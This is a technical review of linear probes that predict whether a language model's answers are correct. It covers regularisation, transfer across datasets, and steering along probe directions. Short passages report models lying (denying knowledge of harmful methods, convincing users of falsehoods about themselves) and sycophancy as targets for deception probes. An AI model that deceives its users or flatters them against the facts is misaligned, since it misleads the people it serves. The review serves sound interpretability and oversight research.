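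| λ/n | Weight kept by signal | Weight kept by cue | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, cue uninformative | AUROC, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99% | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 91% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

In the last column, the new dataset's short answers are more often wrong, with a correlation of −0.3. The unpenalised probe still ranks answers better than chance because the signal outweighs the cue. The strongly penalised probe has lost most of the signal and ranks wrong answers above right ones.

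If the signal has a variance of 1 and the cue a variance of 0.01, a penalty of λ/n = 0.1 instead raises the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.78 when the cue reverses. The same penalty lowers the AUROC on the original dataset from 0.84 to 0.80. A penalty therefore helps with distribution shift if the signal that the datasets share has high variance and the cues specific to one dataset have low variance.

Standardising the two features would stop the penalty from favouring either, but this would not work for the coordinates of a hidden state, because the signal and the cue are usually spread over many of them.

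### The first broad tests

Two 2024 studies tested transfer on many more datasets than earlier work had. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on right and wrong answers that they supplied to LLaMA2-7b-chat. A logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on that dataset but averaged only 54.4% on eight others. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%, close to chance. Some of the loss may come from a misplaced threshold, because the probes as described have no offset and call an answer correct whenever w·h is positive.

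Orgad and colleagues tested how well probes transfer between ten datasets, using the models' own answers. They reported the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, so no probe could score below 0.5, and a probe that ranked every incorrect answer above every correct one would get a perfect score. Most scores were above 0.5, but because of this rule they are weak evidence of transfer.

Their comparison with output confidence is more informative. Transferred probes rarely beat a baseline that used only the lowest logit among the answer's tokens (a logit is a token's score before conversion to a probability). The exceptions were mostly transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as between datasets of factual recall, like TriviaQA and questions about film roles, or between datasets of common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues also chose the layer and token that worked best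 on the target dataset, an advantage the probes would not have in practice.

### Transfer from trivia to other questions

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer correctly from its activations at the end of the question. They trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA and tested them on five other datasets: the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities are in, simple sums, Olympic gold medals and GSM8K's maths word problems. The table gives the AUROCs.

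| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Sums | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
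| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The probes transferred well to questions about cities and to sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", less well to questions about medals, and hardly at all to GSM8K. Since they did well on sums, the difficulty seems to lie in word problems with several steps rather than in arithmetic itself. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead describe the failure as a split between factual and arithmetic correctness.

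Sampling error does not explain the failure on GSM8K. A probe trained on 2,560 questions matched one trained on all 48,540, and the score on GSM8K stayed near chance at every training set size. The activations did contain the signal, since probes trained on each dataset did reasonably well on that same dataset. A stronger L2 penalty could not have helped, because the probe already used the difference of means, which is the direction a probe approaches as the penalty grows.

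The hidden states carried information about correctness that transferred to new datasets better than the wording of the questions did. On TriviaQA, a classifier that saw only a text embedding of the question beat the probe for five of the six models. On the four new datasets other than GSM8K, the probe beat both this classifier and the model's stated confidence in 22 of 24 cases. One of the two exceptions was large, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence reaching 0.913 on sums.

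### Similar tasks transfer better

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained L2-penalised logistic probes on the hidden state at the end of the model's own answer. They used seven datasets and chose λ for each by cross-validation on its training set. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions: TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and SimpleQA. Transfer mostly failed between these and the datasets of biology questions or mathematics problems.

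Other results fit this pattern. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained small neural-network probes to decide when a model should abstain, and transferred them between GSM8K and OlympiadBench, a set of much harder mathematics problems. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained there, and the loss was slightly larger in the other direction. Cavus and colleagues describe results in which small sets of L1-selected neurons also transferred between question-answering datasets, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.87.

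Changing only the prompt usually lowers a probe's performance less than changing the dataset does. *HACK* (2025) studied cases in which a model gives a wrong answer although it has the knowledge to answer correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, moving a probe from one prompt setting to another changed its performance by less than 5%. Rewording the statements lowers performance more. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) transformed true and false statements and measured how unfamiliar the results were, for example by how often their word sequences occur in training text. In OLMo-7B Instruct, probes became steadily worse at separating true statements from false ones as the wording became less familiar.

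A new dataset may also contain inputs that fit neither training label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, included statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A probe with only two classes has to classify such a statement as true or false, and they found that it often did so with confidence. Changing the regularisation strength λ does not give the probe a third class for these statements.

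### Signals that reverse

Cues can also reverse in real models, as in the two-feature example. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones.

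Early layers may represent whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, an association that makes "Paris is in France" true but "Paris is not in France" false. In middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked well on both affirmative and negated statements. A high score on the training task therefore does not identify the layer whose probes transfer best.

Whether a probe transfers also depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes failed to transfer to negated statements on all six of its topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe made almost no difference in the more capable models.

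Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that probes for deception, which is a different label from correctness, gave reversed rankings on one test dataset. In this dataset, a model denies knowing how to do something harmful although it does know. At the two layers they tested, logistic probes trained on other kinds of lies had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13, and difference-of-means probes had 0.14 and 0.19. Probes trained on this dataset reached 0.94 and 0.95, but the comparison is not exact because they read the hidden states after a follow-up question. A stronger L2 penalty is unlikely to repair the reversal, because it would give a probe between the logistic and difference-of-means probes, and both had AUROCs below 0.2.

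### Angles between probes

Studies of transfer often compare the directions of probes trained on different datasets. In Azizian and colleagues' main results, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, but the pair from TriviaQA and NQ was above 0.7. Armstrong and colleagues compared directions from school science, biology and TruthfulQA questions in five models. No cosine exceeded 0.31, and most were smaller than 0.17 in absolute value.

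The probes have more in common than both papers suggest when they describe the directions as nearly orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, whereas two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Azizian and colleagues' model would typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Across pairs of datasets, the cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with how well the probes transferred, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in transfer.

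Plain cosines can also be low for reasons unrelated to the datasets. The earlier example had one loud signal direction and 900 quiet noise directions, and was fitted to 1,000 answers with λ/n = 0.01. In that example, two probes trained on separate samples *from the same dataset* would have a cosine of about 0.09, because each has its own random weights on the quiet directions. Their scores would still have a correlation of 0.999, because those directions contribute almost nothing to the scores.

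A covariance-weighted cosine corrects for this:

cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv).

If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, this is the correlation between the two probes' scores. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that a measure of this type was closely related to AUROC on new kinds of statements, while the plain cosine predicted it poorly. Probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, fictional and logical truths, but poorly to or from sycophancy, where a model agrees with the user against the facts.

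Conclusions about angles can also depend on the penalty. The same paper reports that sycophancy was less aligned with other kinds of truth in chat models than in their base models. For two Qwen models, this difference appeared with a penalty strength of 1 but not 0.0001. A claim about the geometry of truth should therefore hold over a range of penalties.

### Training on several datasets

Training on several datasets can remove a cue that a penalty would keep. In the two-feature example, suppose the probe trains on equal numbers of answers from two datasets, and the cue's correlation with correctness is 0.3 in one and −0.3 in the other. The covariances cancel, so the cue gets a weight of zero for every λ. The probe then uses only the genuine signal and reaches an AUROC of 0.79 on both datasets. This works only if the cue's correlation with correctness varies between the training datasets,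 because the probe cannot distinguish a cue that predicts correctness in all of them from a genuine signal.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea with up to 41 training datasets from 14 types of task. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on the same eight datasets as before.

| Training data | Logistic probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Other tasks only | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| Also other datasets from the same task | 71.4 | 69.5 |
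| Also the test dataset's own training data | 79.1 | 71.6 |

Accuracy on unseen tasks was far above the 54.4% of the probe trained on TruthfulQA alone. It generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if distribution shift, rather than sampling error, had limited the earlier probe.

Liu and colleagues regard the result as evidence for a universal truthfulness direction. But the logistic probe gained another 7.7 points when it could also train on the test dataset, so much of what it uses is specific to each dataset, and some of that may have little to do with truth. Training on XSum, a dataset of news summaries, raised the logistic probe's accuracy there from 65.6% to 90.2%. GPT-4 had written the false summaries but not the true ones, so the probe may have learned to detect GPT-4's writing. GPT-4 also wrote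 wrong answers for several of the other datasets, so the same cue could have helped the probes on unseen tasks.

Azizian and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion using the models' own answers. They held out each of seven datasets in turn and trained a probe on the other six. That probe always did substantially worse on the held-out dataset than a probe trained on it. A probe trained on all seven came close to the specialised ones, so a single linear probe can serve several tasks if it is trained on labels from each. These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who used a far more varied training set but also found that a probe trained on other tasks falls short of one trained on the target.

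A probe trained on pooled datasets may learn to recognise the dataset, as in the medical models. If the training data has equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each dataset, the dataset alone no longer predicts correctness. Reporting the AUROC separately for each dataset shows how well the probe separates right from wrong answers within it.

A probe that ranks answers fairly well on a new dataset may still need a new threshold. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the share of wrong answers accepted as correct below 30% on an unseen task. With the default threshold, the share averaged 34%, and in the worst fifth of cases it was 69% or more. A cautious method that accounts for differences between tasks (a form of conformal prediction) reduced the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

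### Whether a different penalty improves transfer

Very few experiments vary λ or weight decay and then score a correctness probe on unseen datasets. Researchers usually tune the penalty on one dataset and report transfer only for the chosen value. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), for example, searched weight decays from 0.00001 to 0.1 for the best validation score on each dataset, then tested the resulting probes on another dataset. Lee and colleagues found that C = 0.001 worked best on all three of their datasets, but they compared values only within each dataset. They note that direct transfer can be difficult and recalibrate the probe on the new dataset instead.

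Comparisons between types of linear probe come closest to testing whether regularisation helps on new datasets. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an online report, trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight kinds of probe and 18 datasets. Fisher's linear discriminant did better than most on the dataset it was trained on but worst on others. The probe that transferred best used the difference of means, and on average it reached 92.8% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on each dataset. This measure is generous, because on a dataset where the best probe is 60% accurate, guessing with 50% accuracy would score 83%.

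The difference of means also transferred better than logistic regression in Liu and colleagues' test on unseen tasks, by 1.2 points in LLaMA2-7b-chat, 1.3 in the 13-billion-parameter version and 5.0 in Mistral-7b. Logistic regression approaches the difference of means as its penalty grows, so this result suggests that a stronger penalty sometimes helps.

But other results favour logistic regression. After training on TruthfulQA alone, it transferred better by 3.7 points. In one of Moustafa and colleagues' datasets, in which a model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, the logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.84 at the deeper layer, compared with 0.44 for the difference of means. In the two-feature example, either method can transfer better, depending on whether the shared signal is strong or weak. None of these comparisons shows how a probe with a penalty between the two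 extremes would do.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a more direct experiment, which applied weight decay to the language model instead of the probe. It trained small transformers on a task that several rules fit equally well. Without weight decay, 18 of 30 one-layer models learned a rule that was only about 55% accurate on a test set designed to separate the rules. With weight decay, every one-layer model learned another rule. Regularisation can therefore change which of several equally successful rules a network learns. The experiment does not settle whether it can do the same for a probe, because a probe is trained on fixed activations, while a transformer learns its own features.

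### Choosing λ on a held-out dataset

Held-out answers from the training dataset contain the same cues as the training answers, so they can show how much penalty is needed to control sampling error, but they give no information about shift. In the two-feature example with a loud signal and a quiet cue, the probe scores higher on held-out answers with no penalty than with λ/n = 0.1 (0.84 against 0.80), but much lower when the cue reverses (0.66 against 0.78).

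An experimenter who wants the probe to work on new datasets should therefore choose λ by its performance on datasets that the probe has not seen. With K datasets, the procedure is to train on K − 1 of them, score the remaining one, and repeat until each has been left out once. The chosen λ is the one that maximises

(1/K) Σₖ AUROCₖ(λ),

where AUROCₖ(λ) is the score on dataset k of a probe trained on all the others. Maximising the lowest of the K scores instead would guard against reversals. The experimenter then trains a final probe on all K datasets with this λ and reports its score on a further dataset that played no part in the choice. The same procedure can select the layer, which matters at least as much in the experiments with negated statements.

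With only five or six datasets, one unusual dataset can determine which penalty is chosen. That penalty is useful on a new dataset only if the new dataset differs from the training datasets in roughly the way they differ from each other. No choice of penalty can supply information that the training data lack.

An experiment by Azizian and colleagues indicates how much a better choice of settings might help. They trained a more flexible probe, a combination of 16 small neural networks, on six tasks and searched over settings that included weight decay. In one version, they chose the settings using held-out answers from the six training tasks. In another, they chose the settings that scored best on the target task, which requires labelled answers from that task. Even with these settings, the probe did worse than a linear probe trained on the target task. They did not report the effect of weight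 decay separately, but the result suggests that a few labelled answers from the new dataset may help more than a better choice of penalty. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, about 160 labelled answers were enough to train a fairly good probe.

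## Whether the model uses the direction that the probe finds

A probe can predict correctness on new datasets even if the model never uses the direction that the probe found. Training a probe only requires that something in the activations varies with the label, and doesn't check whether later layers respond to it. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers change the activations along it and measure the effect on the output. The strength of the penalty, λ, also affects the result of this test, and the λ that predicts correctness best is often not the one whose direction changes the output most.

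### How an intervention tests a direction

Suppose the later layers respond to the hidden state h only through one weighted sum, u·h, and the probe's direction w has length 1. Moving h by a distance a along w changes that sum by a(u·w). If w is perpendicular to u, this movement doesn't change the output, however well w·h predicts the label. Real models are nonlinear and respond to many directions, but a probe can still pick one that has no effect, because information the model uses can also be present along directions that don't affect the output.

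*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction w to the hidden state h, giving h + aw. *Ablation* removes the hidden state's component along the direction, giving h − (w·h)w. An *interchange* replaces that component with the one from another input. Any large enough change to the hidden state disrupts the model, so experimenters compare the effect with that of a random direction, ideally one that disrupts the model equally on unrelated text.

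An intervention with no effect is hard to interpret. The change may be too small, or the model may carry the same information along other directions. The change may also come too late. A probe at the end of an answer reads a hidden state that the model computes after writing the answer, so changing that state cannot correct the answer.

### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby and colleagues used interchanges to test how an L2 penalty affects a probe's direction. They gave Llama-2-7B prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit gave the decade of birth. They trained linear-regression probes to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from the hidden state at the end of the name. They then copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's hidden state to another's, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the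 first person's.

The intervention loss is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the model's prediction after the swap and that person's true decade. For comparison, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to minimise this loss directly.

| Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
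| Ridge probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction left the loss at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe fitted less closely, but swapping along its direction roughly halved the loss, to 7.1. The ridge probe's direction was 26° from the one trained on interventions, while the unpenalised probe's was 85° away. Swapping along the ridge direction still gave only partial control over the prediction. If every swap moved the prediction the same fraction of the way to its target, a loss of 7.1 would mean moving it about 28% of the way.

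This follows from the ridge formula, since an unpenalised probe puts large weights on directions along which the activations barely vary. Strengthening the penalty lowered the intervention loss only up to a point, after which the loss rose again. One likely reason is that the weights approach the activations' covariances with birth year as λ grows. The activations' largest principal component has a standard deviation of about 160, so even a correlation of 0.01 with birth year would give it a covariance of 1.6. A direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 has a covariance of only 0.6.

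A typical swap also moves the activation about 14 times as far along the ridge direction as along the unpenalised one, because people's values vary that much more along the ridge direction. The experiment shows that natural variation along the unpenalised direction does not affect the predicted decade, but a larger change might. The researchers also searched the 100 principal components with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe and found no direction that changed the output, but those components account for only 35% of the probe's squared weight.

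In the main experiment, the researchers fitted and tested the probes on the same names. In one check with 20% of the names held out, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28. An experimenter who tuned λ on held-out names would therefore have rejected the unpenalised probe anyway. On Llama-2-7B, the result mostly shows that overfitting harms both prediction and intervention.

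The small transformer in the same study shows more clearly that a probe can predict well without finding directions the model uses. Its training sequences come from a known random process, so the researchers could calculate the correct output after any intervention. On held-out sequences, the unpenalised probe's error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's (0.0004 against 0.005), yet interventions along its directions had almost no effect. Tuning λ for prediction would therefore have selected the wrong probe for finding directions the model uses.

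These results apply to correctness probes only by analogy, because birth year is continuous and correctness probes usually use logistic regression. Emneby and colleagues chose λ from about a dozen values by intervention loss, which gave the ridge probe an advantage in the intervention test. They did not report the intervention loss of a probe with λ tuned for prediction in the usual way.

### The best penalty for steering

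Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, varied the penalty in a classification task and measured prediction and steering at every setting. Their directions have the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Σ is the covariance within each class, I is the identity matrix and Δμ is the difference of means. A small λ gives a direction close to Fisher's discriminant if there are enough examples to estimate Σ, and a large one gives the difference of means. They tested three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on true and false answers from TruthfulQA and on positive and negative reviews. To compare directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each push so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

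The probes predicted correctness best when λ was about equal to the average variance of a coordinate, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with a larger λ, between 10 and 316 times the average variance. On TruthfulQA, the direction with λ equal to the average variance shifted the model's preference for true answers 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

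For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered better than either. Their advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. But in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and task, the best λ for steering was at least as large as the best λ for prediction.

This fits the distinction between filters and patterns. Adding a filter to a hidden state also changes the activations of neurons that the filter uses only to cancel noise, whereas adding the difference of means changes the activations in the way that true and false answers differ.

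### Large weights and influential features

Changing the penalty can also change which features appear important while barely affecting accuracy. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged factual statements after being told to answer wrongly. They described its hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each one as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a dictionary of 16,384.

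The training accuracy of a logistic probe stayed between 0.980 and 1.000 with no penalty and with C = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. But of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe, about 23 remained in the top 30 at C = 1, 18 at C = 0.1 and only 4 at C = 0.01. A list of the features a probe "relies on" therefore depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. Because these are training accuracies, they do not show which penalty would give the best predictions on new statements.

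Tiwari and colleagues instead used the truth direction from *Truth is Universal* for their main experiment, because finding it doesn't require choosing a penalty. Removing this direction from the hidden state changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so it affects the output. They then removed sets of 16 features to see which accounted for the effect.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
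|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both alignment and effect on the output | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest estimated effect on the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed few answers because alignment ignores how strongly a feature is active. Taking activation into account nearly tripled the effect. The probe's weights therefore helped find influential features only when combined with the activations they multiply. The study covers one layer of one model, and the features come from an imperfect reconstruction of its hidden states.

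### Steering towards correct answers

If a direction represents correctness and the model uses it, we might expect steering along it to correct some wrong answers. Vankadaru and colleagues tested this on the four medical question-answering models in which they had found readable signals. They changed the first principal component, the difference-of-means direction, or the neurons that contributed most to the layer's output. They derived these interventions from 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

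None of the interventions gave reliable control. Changing the selected neurons shifted the models' output by 0.012 on the study's scale, while changing random neurons shifted it by 0.008, and the 95% interval for the difference included zero (−0.0002 to 0.0096). Stronger interventions did not make correct answers more likely. After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

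Some of these tests had little chance of detecting an effect. Llama-3.1 got only 89 questions wrong in one dataset, which leaves about 18 wrong answers in the test portion. The interventions barely changed the output at any strength, and Vankadaru and colleagues do not report checking whether the same method can steer another behaviour. They also did not steer along the weights of their L2-penalised probe. The results rule out large benefits from these interventions on the larger datasets, but do not show that the models make no use of the signal.

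*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) provides a stronger test, also with medical exam questions. (This Liu is not the lead author of the study on a universal truthfulness direction.) Liu focused on wrong answers to questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, so the model was able to answer them correctly. None of 29 versions of steering, including some along a probe's weights, reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. In the main version, accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 2.4).

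The pushes were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, and the same code steered the model towards refusing requests. Adding the general difference between correct and incorrect answers lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. A small neural network trained to modify the hidden states raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so the failure may be specific to adding a fixed direction.

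Tests on smaller models gave similar results. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles. By the end of the model's reasoning, linear probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether its final answer would be correct. Even when the researchers used a direction trained to make correct answers more likely, they fixed at most 5 of 256 test answers and made 3 correct answers wrong. In the looped models, Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a correctness direction. None consistently raised the success rate on new questions, although these tests were small.

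*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering Qwen2-7B-Instruct along the weights of an L2-penalised logistic probe, trained on TruthfulQA, changed how often the model answered correctly. On 617 held-out questions, the error rate was 0.61 with the strongest push towards "incorrect", 0.56 without steering and 0.52 with the strongest push towards "correct". Random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point, and five other models showed the same pattern. The improvement over the unsteered model was about four percentage points, and the researchers scored answers by keyword overlap, a crude measure of correctness.

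TruthfulQA may be unusually suited to steering. Its questions invite common misconceptions, so a model may often already encode the true answer and only need steering to make it more likely. A medical diagnosis or an arithmetic solution needs specific facts or calculations, which adding the same direction to the activations for every question cannot supply.

A model might instead use a correctness signal to decide whether to answer at all. Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models questions from PopQA and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. They steered along the difference in activations between questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts and those it did answer correctly. The share of "I don't know" responses rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model rarely repeated its wrong answer, but by only 2 to 5 points where it gave the same wrong answer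 consistently.

Steering along the probe's direction seldom turned wrong answers into right ones, and steering along random directions did so about as often. The probe's direction does not measure correctness alone, because the models had declined to answer most of the questions in the first group. But the experiment shows that steering along a direction can influence a model's behaviour without making its answers more accurate.

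### What a detector needs

Whether the model uses the probe's direction may not matter to someone who only wants to flag wrong answers. A probe can detect errors that it cannot correct, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. In Liu's experiments, a correctness probe was useful even though steering had failed. It reached an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, compared with 0.569 for the best of five measures of output uncertainty. Keeping only the 60% of answers with the highest probe scores raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. Using the probe to choose among ten sampled answers raised accuracy by 5.3 points over a single answer, though taking the most common of the ten raised it by 7.4 points.

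Choosing a detector's λ by its effect on interventions would be a mistake, because the penalties that worked best for steering in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments gave worse predictions. The reply fails only when someone uses the probe's accuracy as evidence of how the model works or how to change its answers.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The probe can flag wrong answers to new questions | A good score on held-out questions |
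| The model uses the probe's direction | A larger change in output than random directions cause with the same side effects |
| A particular neuron or feature matters | A larger effect from changing it than from changing comparable ones |
| Steering along the direction corrects errors | Higher accuracy on new questions, after subtracting answers that steering spoils |

A direction can change the model's output without representing correctness. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features that ranked high in both alignment and effect on the output, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Those features may influence how readily the model says "True", whether or not the statement is true.
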